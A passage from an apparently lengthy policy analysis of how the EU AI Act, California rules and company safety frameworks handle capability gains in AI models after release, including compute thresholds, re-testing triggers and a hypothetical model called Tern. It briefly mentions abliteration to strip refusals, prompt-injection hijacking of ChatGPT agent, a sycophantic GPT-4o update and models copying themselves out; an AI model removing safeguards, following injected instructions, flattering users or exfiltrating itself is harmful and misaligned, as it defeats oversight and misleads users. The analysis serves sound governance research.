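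The Commission acknowledges that few companies are likely to exceed the limit soon. In the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, the most compute-intensive enhancement used about 10% of the original training compute, and several used 0.1% or less, so all of them would fall below the one-third limit. For the example model, fine-tuning at 0.1% would use 5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/300 of the limit. Companies such as Cursor, which added both pretraining and reinforcement learning to an open-weight model, are more likely to come near it.

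Removing safeguards can take even less compute. The *Thomson* compute tables include an "abliteration trial", named after a technique for making a model stop refusing requests. It used eight chips for 15 minutes, or 4.86 × 10^18 FLOP, which is nearly 7,000 times less than the lower of the two substitute limits.

The test also fits poorly with how capability grows, because the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much the model changes. Suppose, as in the earlier example of compute-equivalent gain, that a benchmark score rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Adding a third more compute through ordinary training would raise the score by 10 × log₁₀(4/3), or about 1.2 points, while a fivefold compute-equivalent gain would raise it by about 7. The comparison is a little unfair, because a company that uses a third of the original compute to train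 a specific skill will probably gain much more than 1.2 points on that skill.

The one-third figure does not strictly bind the Commission, whose guidelines call it indicative and say that each case needs its own assessment. Officials could therefore decide that a modification using less compute had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The Commission's published answers to common questions make this sound less likely, because they say that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute.

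In the same answers, the Commission explains that it set the bar this high so that "the vast majority of developers" can build on existing models without excessive regulation. This benefits small firms, but also large companies whose modifications stay below the one-third threshold.

### Who is responsible for smaller changes

The Commission justifies the one-third test partly on the grounds that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably anticipate how a modification above the one-third threshold will change the risk, so the modifier has to assess it. This implies that the original provider should anticipate the effects of smaller modifications, which is consistent with the Code of Practice's rules on elicitation and safety margins.

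This arrangement is reasonable for a model above 10^25 FLOP, as long as its provider tests well. It does not work for a model below the threshold, because the original provider has no systemic-risk duties and the modifier usually doesn't acquire any. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 would trigger the presumption if a single company had done all the training. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so under the indicative test the second company does not become a provider. Erben and colleagues had suggested basing notification in such cases on the combined total.

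With fine-tuning services, it can be unclear who has modified the model, because the customer supplies the data but the original developer usually runs the training. The Commission would decide case by case, and says control over the weights may be an important factor. If it treats the developer as the modifier, the one-third test does not apply and the developer's existing duties cover the change.

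Regulators could instead measure how much a modified model has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, discusses comparing the two versions' capabilities or their answers to individual questions, as well as indirect measures such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. A direct comparison could catch an important modification that uses little compute, but somebody would have to test every modified model that might matter, which a compute threshold avoids.

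A scaffold uses no training compute, so its builder doesn't become a model provider under the one-third test, however much the scaffold adds to the model's capabilities. But the builder may still be the provider of an AI system, and the AI Act has separate rules for systems that depend largely on what the system is for. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that new duties can arise when somebody modifies a system or uses it in a new context, such as using an ordinary system in an area that the Act classes as high-risk.

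High-risk areas include hiring, education and law enforcement. A company that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants can take on substantial duties even if the model becomes no more capable. A company that builds a much better scaffold for finding software flaws may take on few duties, because a gain in capability does not by itself make a system high-risk. CERRE adds that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine.

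### Ord's objection

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, argued in early 2025 that greater use of inference compute could undermine training-compute thresholds altogether. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, starts from studies which suggest that a tenfold increase in inference compute often helps as much as increasing pretraining compute by a factor of roughly 3 to 10. This gives a rule of thumb:

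effective training compute ≈ actual training compute × (increase in inference compute)^0.7.

Ord's example is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the usual inference compute. Since 10,000^0.7 is about 630, the model would perform like one trained with 6.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Either figure is far above the EU and California thresholds, although the model's actual training compute is a tenth of the lower one. By the same rule, the fivefold gain in the earlier example would take about ten times the usual inference compute.

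Ord points out that a user could use an ordinary budget for most tasks and a very large one for a few important problems.

The exponent of 0.7 is a rough average and cannot hold for all tasks and budgets. Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau where more inference compute doesn't help, though companies were quickly finding ways to raise that plateau. AISI's later results also varied by task, with large gains in hacking but almost none in medical advice. Ord's example is therefore plausible for some kinds of hacking or mathematics, but not every small model with a large budget is equal to a frontier model.

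The present rules use training compute to identify models that might be dangerous, and a developer knows that total before release. If the threshold also counted users' inference compute, whether the same weights were regulated could depend on which customer used them. The developer would not know in advance whether its model would be regulated, and for an open-weight model it could not find out later either.

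As a possible repair, Ord suggests a rule that covers all models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, and also models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, if their developers trained them to make good use of large inference budgets. The rule would still depend only on the model, so a regulator could apply it before release. But it would need a test for "good use", and since reasoning at length is now a standard ability, the lower threshold might cover most serious language models. Ord accepts that the repair would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

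The objection is weaker when developers use inference compute during training. A company might have a model work through millions of problems, keep the best solutions and train a new model on them. If the solutions aren't public, the EU method counts the compute used to generate them, including the ones the company discards. The threshold mainly misses the compute used to run the finished model.

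### The case for a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight and further scrutiny. Evaluations would then show what a selected model can do. Supporters of compute thresholds mostly do not claim that the number measures danger. *Beyond Training* finds a similar position emerging among critics, who still consider thresholds useful as an initial screen but not as the whole system.

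Erben and colleagues want the threshold to pick out roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against lowering it whenever smaller models become more capable, because that would also bring in many older and weaker models. They think regulators should respond to the spread of capabilities mainly by other means. This is a good argument against lowering the threshold to cover the model in the worked example. To cover a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the EU would have to halve its figure, and it would then cover every other model trained with that much compute, with or without the new tools.

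They also say the approach would fail if companies kept reusing the same base models and greatly improved them through post-training that takes little compute, because capability would then rise while training compute hardly changed. They saw no sign of this in 2025, and later evidence doesn't show that such improvements have replaced training at the frontier, where better base models still account for large differences in results. But harm is possible even if the filter misses only a few smaller models, and nobody has to test those models for systemic risk before or after their capabilities improve.

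### Proposals to change the EU figure

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. Most pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to reduce the burden on local firms. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26, with a review twice a year, because they thought the existing figure would include too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projection for the number of models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 was extremely uncertain, with confidence intervals reaching from 25 to 2,007.

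An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for 2026 and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Those criteria are a more promising way than the threshold to cover models that improve without further training, because they can include tools and measured capabilities.

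By April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts expected tens of models to pass the old one within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). *Thomson*'s developers were still using the 10^25 threshold in August 2026, and there is no sign that the Commission has adopted a change since. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

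Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP would let regulators concentrate on fewer models, but more capability could then be added through later improvements without triggering the presumption. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which the presumption now covers, would fall below the new threshold and could then gain the equivalent of 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The substitute limit for modifiers, used when a systemic-risk model's size is unknown, is a third of the threshold, so it would also rise tenfold, to about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than three times the total compute that now triggers the presumption for a new model.

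## Voluntary re-testing by developers and the UK AI Security Institute

A training-compute threshold does not capture capability gains from better scaffolds or from users buying more tokens. Developers' early safety policies called for new tests after a set number of months as well as after a large increase in compute, so the tests would eventually have revealed gains from tools and prompting. The leading companies have since replaced most of these fixed triggers with their own judgement of whether a model or its use has changed significantly.

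### How Anthropic's trigger changed

Anthropic promised to re-test its models every three months, but about a year later, on 15 October 2024, version 2.0 of its policy lengthened the interval to six months. In a review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that its latest evaluations had finished three days late because staff were still improving their elicitation. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company had found that a three-month cycle led its teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. The longer cycle may well have produced better measurements, but it also gave users twice as long to find new elicitation methods between tests.

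Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, shows how the six-month rule worked. Staff first made a quick assessment of new models and, as needed, of existing ones. A model then had to go through full testing if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had done so. Let *E* be the model's effective compute, *E*₀ that of the last fully tested model, and *t* the number of months over which better fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. The rule required a full test if

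*E*/*E*₀ ≥ 4 or *t* ≥ 6.

The elicitation methods included better prompts and scaffolds. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar months because it could not measure their effect more precisely. If someone had published a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 one month after a full test, the next full test could still have been five months away. A gain of that size from training would have triggered a new test at once, but Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of the pretrained model, so the scaffold would have counted only towards the six months. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could order a test sooner.

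If Anthropic could not show through a full test that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it and add stronger safeguards. If it could not add them in time, even with interim measures, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. The company aimed to finish the testing and decide within about a month.

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite dated 24 February 2026, dropped both triggers. Anthropic (2026) explained the rewrite as a whole but gave no separate reason for this change. It mainly complained that the capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results were not good evidence that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous,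 and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. These problems weaken the case for a fixed schedule, because repeating the quick tests every six months adds very little if a model already passes them.

Anthropic also said that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have forced it to adopt very costly safeguards or even to pause.

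The current rules are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026. It was still the latest version when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all the models it has publicly deployed, along with some that only its own staff use. The report gives the evidence about each model's capabilities, describes the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a single model in two cases:

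- it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed in public
- it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models, in which case it has 30 days.

Anthropic therefore still reconsiders its released models at least twice a year. Each report must include evaluations and their results, but the policy does not require Anthropic to rerun them with newer scaffolds or larger token budgets. Neither of the two special cases covers a released model that users have learned to get more out of. If a new agent framework made last year's Claude much better at biology, Anthropic would not have to publish anything about it until the next regular report.

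Even then, the discussion might be short. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) spends more than 60 pages on misalignment, mostly on Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2". The section on the company's other models is about one page long. Some imbalance is reasonable because the newest models probably pose the greatest misalignment risk, but one page leaves little room for new test results on older models.

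Williams and Freund think the Risk Reports make Anthropic considerably more transparent, particularly about models it uses internally, but they point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. Anthropic must seek an outside review if a report covers a model above the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. It must also seek one if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has an oversight role at Anthropic, requests it, though the company may keep that review private.

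METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, still sets a fixed schedule for testing released models. Once a model passes certain preliminary thresholds, the company tests it for dangerous capabilities before deployment and at least every six months afterwards, to monitor the effect of better post-training enhancements. The company also tests any model trained with at least four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. METR calls many of the details illustrative, and a company that adopts the template can change them.

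### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations whenever a model's effective compute more than doubled. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, instead lists the kinds of deployment that need an assessment. These include any agentic system that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. They also include significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as offering fine-tuning, publishing the weights or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. An incremental update needs an assessment if it brings an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

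This list matches the ways models improve better than a compute multiple does, because a new agent can require an assessment even if nobody has retrained the model. But it only covers changes that OpenAI makes, so it doesn't apply when an outsider builds a powerful scaffold on top of the API. The clause on incremental updates is also partly circular, because OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether the gain is unexpectedly large.

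In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices fit the legal requirements of California and the EU. OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind initially set the most explicit intervals for re-testing. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, of May 2024, it aimed to evaluate models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The third version, of September 2025, gives no such figures. In it, Google DeepMind says it will evaluate its most powerful models regularly and carry out a further risk assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This duty ends when the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one. A model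 can stay in use long after its developer has released a better one, so people may continue to find new uses for it when Google DeepMind no longer has to reassess it.

| Policy | Increase in effective compute | Elapsed time | Other triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | 4 times | 6 months of better fine-tuning and elicitation | Decision of the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A significantly more capable public model, or a significantly riskier internal one |
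| OpenAI, April 2025 | No fixed figure | No fixed interval | New frontier model, major new agent, changed deployment, unexpectedly large gain |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of progress in fine-tuning | None specified |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No fixed figure | "Regularly" | New capabilities or materially better performance in a later version |
| METR's template | 4 times | 6 months | Passing a preliminary threshold |

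### ChatGPT agent: assessing a whole system

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It could operate websites through a browser, run code in a terminal and read a user's email and other accounts. In the system card, OpenAI assessed the agent together with these tools. The assessment covered the areas that the Preparedness Framework tracks, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also covered risks that barely affect a plain chatbot, above all prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

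OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology and chemistry, which it had not done for any earlier release. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as a precaution. It did not treat the agent as "High" in the other two areas.

Because of the "High" rating, OpenAI added safeguards against biological misuse. A classifier checked whether a conversation was about biology, and if it was, a second model checked whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could also suspend accounts, and it offered rewards to people who found ways around the protections. To guard against prompt injection, OpenAI made the agent ask for confirmation before actions with real consequences, such as a purchase, and required users to supervise it on sensitive websites. It also switched off ChatGPT's memory feature for the agent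 at launch so that an attacker could not use the agent to extract stored memories.

Most of the second group of safeguards would be pointless for a model without a browser or access to accounts, and testing the weights alone could not have shown that the product needed them. The biology rating is harder to interpret because both *w* and *s* had changed since o3, which had stayed below "High". OpenAI had trained a new model for the agent, using reinforcement learning on tasks that required several tools. The higher rating could be due to the tools, the training or greater caution.

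Testing continued after the launch. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that US government testers had found two new security flaws in the agent. By combining these with a known method of hijacking AI agents, an attacker could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the testers' report. AISI had meanwhile sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the company's biological safeguards, including those of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In response, OpenAI retrained classifiers, repaired software and changed how it enforced its policies.

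### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic handled a jump in its models' hacking ability by controlling who could use them. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public with added safeguards and gave Mythos 5, the version without them, only to trusted partners.

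The restricted period gave defenders about two months with this class of model before the public had it, and gave Anthropic time to prepare the safeguards. It also kept *R*(*t*) small while Anthropic was still learning what the model could do. It is hard to say how much danger the restriction averted. A review by Epoch AI in June found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

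Fable 5 was also a new model, not a later release of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not re-test one snapshot and then lift its restrictions. The sequence is still a good example of staged release for a class of models.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, although the company's own policy did not require this. Version 2.2 listed hacking as an ability that needed investigation, but set no threshold for it. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed the policy's references to cyber operations, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns hacking specifically. Anthropic deserves credit for going further than its written rules, but outsiders cannot hold a company to its judgement as they can to a published commitment.

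Anthropic's old policy had implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but version 3.0 removed that language. Williams and Freund were less worried than other critics because they had already thought a pause unlikely. On 30 November, however, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) described the same announcement as a delay in training. Pausing new models does not by itself address capability gains in the models that customers already use.

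### The UK institute's schedule

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave more reasons for re-testing models than any of the three companies did. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, reported that it tested models both before and after deployment. The institute used the later tests to monitor how systems performed in use and to provide a baseline for judging new ones.

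The institute then described a more sophisticated approach that it had not yet adopted. It would test a model that exceeded the previous state of the art, during training or after release. It would test again after significant changes to a deployed system, such as a new web search tool, a longer context window or a new fine-tuning service, and after significant developments elsewhere, such as a third party releasing a new agent framework or discovering a way around safeguards.

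Company policies mostly leave out the last of these triggers. A developer knows when it adds a tool to its own product, but someone has to follow outside research to know when a model has become more useful without any action by the developer. A public institute that already compares models from several companies is well placed to do this, but it would need the staff to repeat its tests whenever an important new method appeared.

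AISI planned to limit the work by testing in tiers. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. If they show a worrying increase in capabilities, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming. The most serious cases get several weeks of work, which can include trials of how much the model helps human users.

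This saves effort only if the automated tests identify the models that need further testing. AISI said these tests give low confidence of finding a model's most advanced capabilities, and it treated the risk of false negatives as an open question. The risk is a particular problem when a new scaffold prompts the re-test, because automated tests that don't use the scaffold would return the old score and the model would not reach the next tier.

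AISI has since published a good deal about models already on the market, mostly as research on evaluation methods. In its experiments, larger token budgets let the best models complete much longer hacking tasks. These experiments are in effect re-tests in which only *i* changes, and a developer that based its risk assessment on the smaller budget would have good reason to revisit it. But AISI does not rule on whether a model may stay on sale, and in *Early lessons* it said the science was too young for AISI to certify any system as safe.

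### What the re-tests have changed

There seems to be no clear public case in which a scheduled re-test raised the risk level of a model already on sale. This is only weak evidence that released models stay within their margins, because developers replace models every few months and a model may be withdrawn before anyone has studied it with newer methods. A company can also re-test a model, find nothing and not publish the result.

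Companies have mostly changed risk levels around the launch of a new model or product. Anthropic first activated its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. OpenAI raised its biology rating two months later with ChatGPT agent. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments. Companies can evidently act quickly on a test result when they are preparing a release and staff are already examining the model closely.

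Developers have released several models and updates without publishing a new safety report at the time. OpenAI did not actively announce the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In the same month it released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. None of these cases shows that a dangerous capability went undetected, and GPT-4.1 may well have been less capable than models OpenAI had already assessed. But in each case the company alone decided whether the change was large enough to report, and outsiders had no test results they could use to check that decision.

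The clearest dispute over an existing classification concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The company considers this threshold met if, among other conditions, it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. In the company's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice the normal rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, because two years of progress would happen in one.

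For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the outside reviewers had access to extensive non-public data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so.

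Five days later Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on how fast its research was advancing and on the models it expected to build, rather than on the observed abilities of existing models. The day before the filing, the company had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because a company's research can speed up through many models and the tools around them. For the same reason, re-testing a single model snapshot could not have settled whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

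METR could question the classification because it had seen the company's internal data. Anthropic has begun to make such access more regular. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company now works with embedded evaluators, outside experts whose access is meant to resemble an employee's. They could push for a new test as soon as staff discover a better way to use a released model, without waiting for the next Risk Report. But their access would give them no special insight into what customers and others outside the company build with the model.

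## The EU duty to reassess a model throughout its life

In the EU, a company whose model poses systemic risk must keep assessing that risk for as long as the model is on the market. The largest developers have agreed to follow a procedure that also covers changes made by outsiders, such as a new scaffold. Company policies mostly leave these changes out. But the most detailed rules are voluntary, and in most cases the developer decides whether a change is big enough to matter.

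### Which rules are binding

The AI Act legally binds any company that puts a covered model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The clearest statement that this work must continue after release is Recital 114, under which providers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks" along the model's entire lifecycle. Recitals, the explanatory text before the Act's articles, help courts interpret the law but don't create duties by themselves.

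The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how it interprets the AI Act. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a company that reads the Act differently should expect to have to defend its reading.

The Code of Practice, which companies can choose to sign, sets out the reassessment procedure. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories follow the Code, and it may reduce a fine for commitments they have kept. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the Act, and it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The Code is meant to be temporary. Once the EU has approved harmonised technical standards, companies that follow those standards will be legally presumed to comply.

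### One lifecycle instead of many snapshots

According to the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Anything the provider later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers create one version of a model from another in many ways, such as merging weights or storing them with less precision, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

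A model's snapshots share a single lifecycle, so a developer has to keep assessing risk after a snapshot passes its tests. If each snapshot were a separate model, the developer could consider its work on that snapshot finished at that point. The Commission expects ongoing checks, plus more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before important decisions about the model.

The *Code of Practice* also defines a model broadly. Versions with different tools or safeguards can all count as one model, and the assessment has to cover all the versions that together create the risk. These include the most advanced versions, the same versions with few or no safeguards, and any version that many people use. The relevant chapter applies to models, not AI systems, but signatories accept that they should also consider the software around the model and the computing resources available when people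 run it, as far as they can reasonably foresee them. In the formula *C* = *f*(*w*, *s*, *i*, *a*), the assessment therefore covers *s* and *i* as well as the weights. The Code covers the special assets *a* in much less detail, although it lists substitute tests for classified material among the possible methods.

Monitoring under the Code continues until the provider takes the model off the market. Under Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025, the duty to reassess a model ends sooner, once the company deploys a more capable one.

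### Checks between full assessments

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, its policy for managing systemic risk. Measure 1.1 of the Code requires the company to name and justify the trigger points at which it will run extra, lighter evaluations. Under Measure 1.2, these triggers can depend on factors such as elapsed time, training compute, the number of people with access, inference compute, or "affordances", which are what the model can use, such as tools or physical equipment. A company might run its automated tests every three months, whenever it quadruples the number of tokens a customer can use on a task, and whenever it connects the model to a new tool or piece of equipment.

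The Code does not prescribe any particular trigger or interval for light tests. A company could choose only triggers under its own control, and then a better scaffold published by an outsider would not prompt a light test. Light tests also need not meet the Code's elicitation standard, so, like AISI's automated tests, they could miss what a new scaffold adds.

If a light test, an incident or other information suggests a problem, the company widens its assessment or carries out a full one. In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each of them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again. It can keep any part of an earlier assessment that still holds.

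Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to monitor their models after release. The Code's suggested methods include collecting feedback from users, paying people who report flaws, and watching software repositories and online forums for new patterns of use. A company that sells its own products based on the model must monitor it there too. The suggested methods cover places where a new scaffold is likely to appear, though how much such monitoring can detect is a separate question.

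The same measure gives outside evaluators a role after release. Signatories must offer an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' written reasoning where it exists. Evaluators can then try methods that the company hasn't thought of. A company may not train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the Code doesn't specify a minimum number of evaluators.

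### When a company must update its safety case

The signatory must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, by the time a model goes on the market. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, describe the safety margin, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold.

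This list of conditions could be one of the most useful parts of the Code. If a company writes that its justification fails once a public scaffold raises the model's hacking score by ten points, its staff and the AI Office know what to look for. A vague condition such as "significant capability gains" would be nearly useless, but the measure doesn't specify how precise the conditions must be.

Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

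- one of the conditions listed in the report has come true
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances have changed or will change materially, for instance through post-training, new tools or more inference compute
- people use the model, or build it into AI systems, in materially different ways
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss
- new developments suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because testing methods have improved.

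The measure also covers changes that the developer did not make. If researchers discover a much better way of prompting an old model, the last example can apply even though the company has changed neither the weights nor the product. In the same situation, Anthropic's current policy would let Anthropic wait for its next regular Risk Report.

The deadline for an update depends on what caused it. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an update, it must complete the full assessment and the new report before it puts the change on the market. Otherwise, it has "a reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the reason for the update. After approving the new report, the company has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. It can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends the most important parts right away and the AI Office considers that it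 is acting in good faith.

There is also a fixed schedule for a company's most capable models on the market. The company must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, based on a full assessment, unless

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report or update
- the company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month
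- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

A company that releases a more capable model every five months might never have to make a scheduled update. Each model would no longer be among the most capable by the time its six months ended, and if the next release were slightly late, the second exception could apply until it came out. The company could keep selling the older models and would have to reassess them only if it had a specific reason to.

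### One model over a year

A hypothetical company that has signed the Code releases a model called Tern on 10 January. As in the earlier example of a safety margin, the model's measured hacking score is 35 points. Adding 8 points for later gains and 5 for uncertainty brings the total to 48, just below the danger threshold of 50. The company writes in the Model Report that its justification will fail if the measured score plus the uncertainty allowance reaches 50.

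In March the company wants to give Tern a debugger. New tools are one of the company's trigger points, so it runs a light test, and Tern scores 39 with the debugger. The company decides that this is a material change and does a full assessment before it offers the tool to anyone. Because the debugger accounts for 4 of the 8 points of expected gain, the company adds only 4 for later improvements, and the total is again 48 (39 + 4 + 5). It updates the report and launches the tool on 1 April.

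On 10 June a university group publishes a scaffold that raises Tern's score from 39 to 47. With the allowance for uncertainty, the total is 52 before the company adds anything for future gains, so the condition in the report is met. The company didn't make the change, so it couldn't assess it first. Its staff find the scaffold on 20 June. A new round of tests takes the Code's usual 20 business days and ends in the second half of July.

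After recording the new score, the company has to make the risk acceptable again, so it limits Tern's more advanced hacking work to customers it has vetted and blocks similar requests from everyone else. Tern would still score 47 without safeguards, but fewer people can now use it at that level. The AI Office gets the updated report in August, about two months after the scaffold came out.

If the company's staff had missed the scaffold, the company would still have had to reassess the model on schedule. The Code's wording suggests that the six-month period restarts with each update, so the next report would have been due on 1 October. The full assessment requires state-of-the-art elicitation, and by then the scaffold would have been public for more than three months, so testers should have known about it.

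The exceptions could remove even the duty to submit the October report. The company would not owe it if it planned to release a more capable model on 20 October. It might also think it was exempt because it hadn't touched Tern since April and so believed the model's capabilities had not changed. That would be wrong, because extra tools and inference compute count as ways capabilities change, but a company that had not looked for new scaffolds could make this mistake in good faith.

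The following January, a year after Tern's release, the company has to review its Framework under Measure 1.3. It must check whether the procedures are adequate and whether it has followed them. If it had missed the scaffold in June, it could use the review to add a trigger for methods that others publish.

### Deadlines for serious incidents

The Code is much more specific about incidents that have already done harm. Measure 9.3 sets the following deadlines for a first report to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities.

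| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, or was reasonably likely to have been involved. The company sends updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and its final report is due within 60 days after that.

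None of these deadlines applies to a gain in capability that has not yet hurt anyone. A near miss does not require an incident report either, although it can be a reason to update the Model Report. In Tern's case, the company would have had a "reasonable" time to respond to the discovery of the scaffold. If someone had used the same scaffold to attack a power grid, the company would have had to report the attack to the authorities within two days.

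### Who decides what is material

The Code's glossary defines terms such as "appropriate" and "state of the art", but not "material". The most natural interpretation is that a change is material if it undermines the company's own justification. A capability gain does this if it uses up the safety margin, but not if it fits comfortably within it. Companies therefore have a reason to set generous margins and describe them clearly, because they would then have to update their reports less often.

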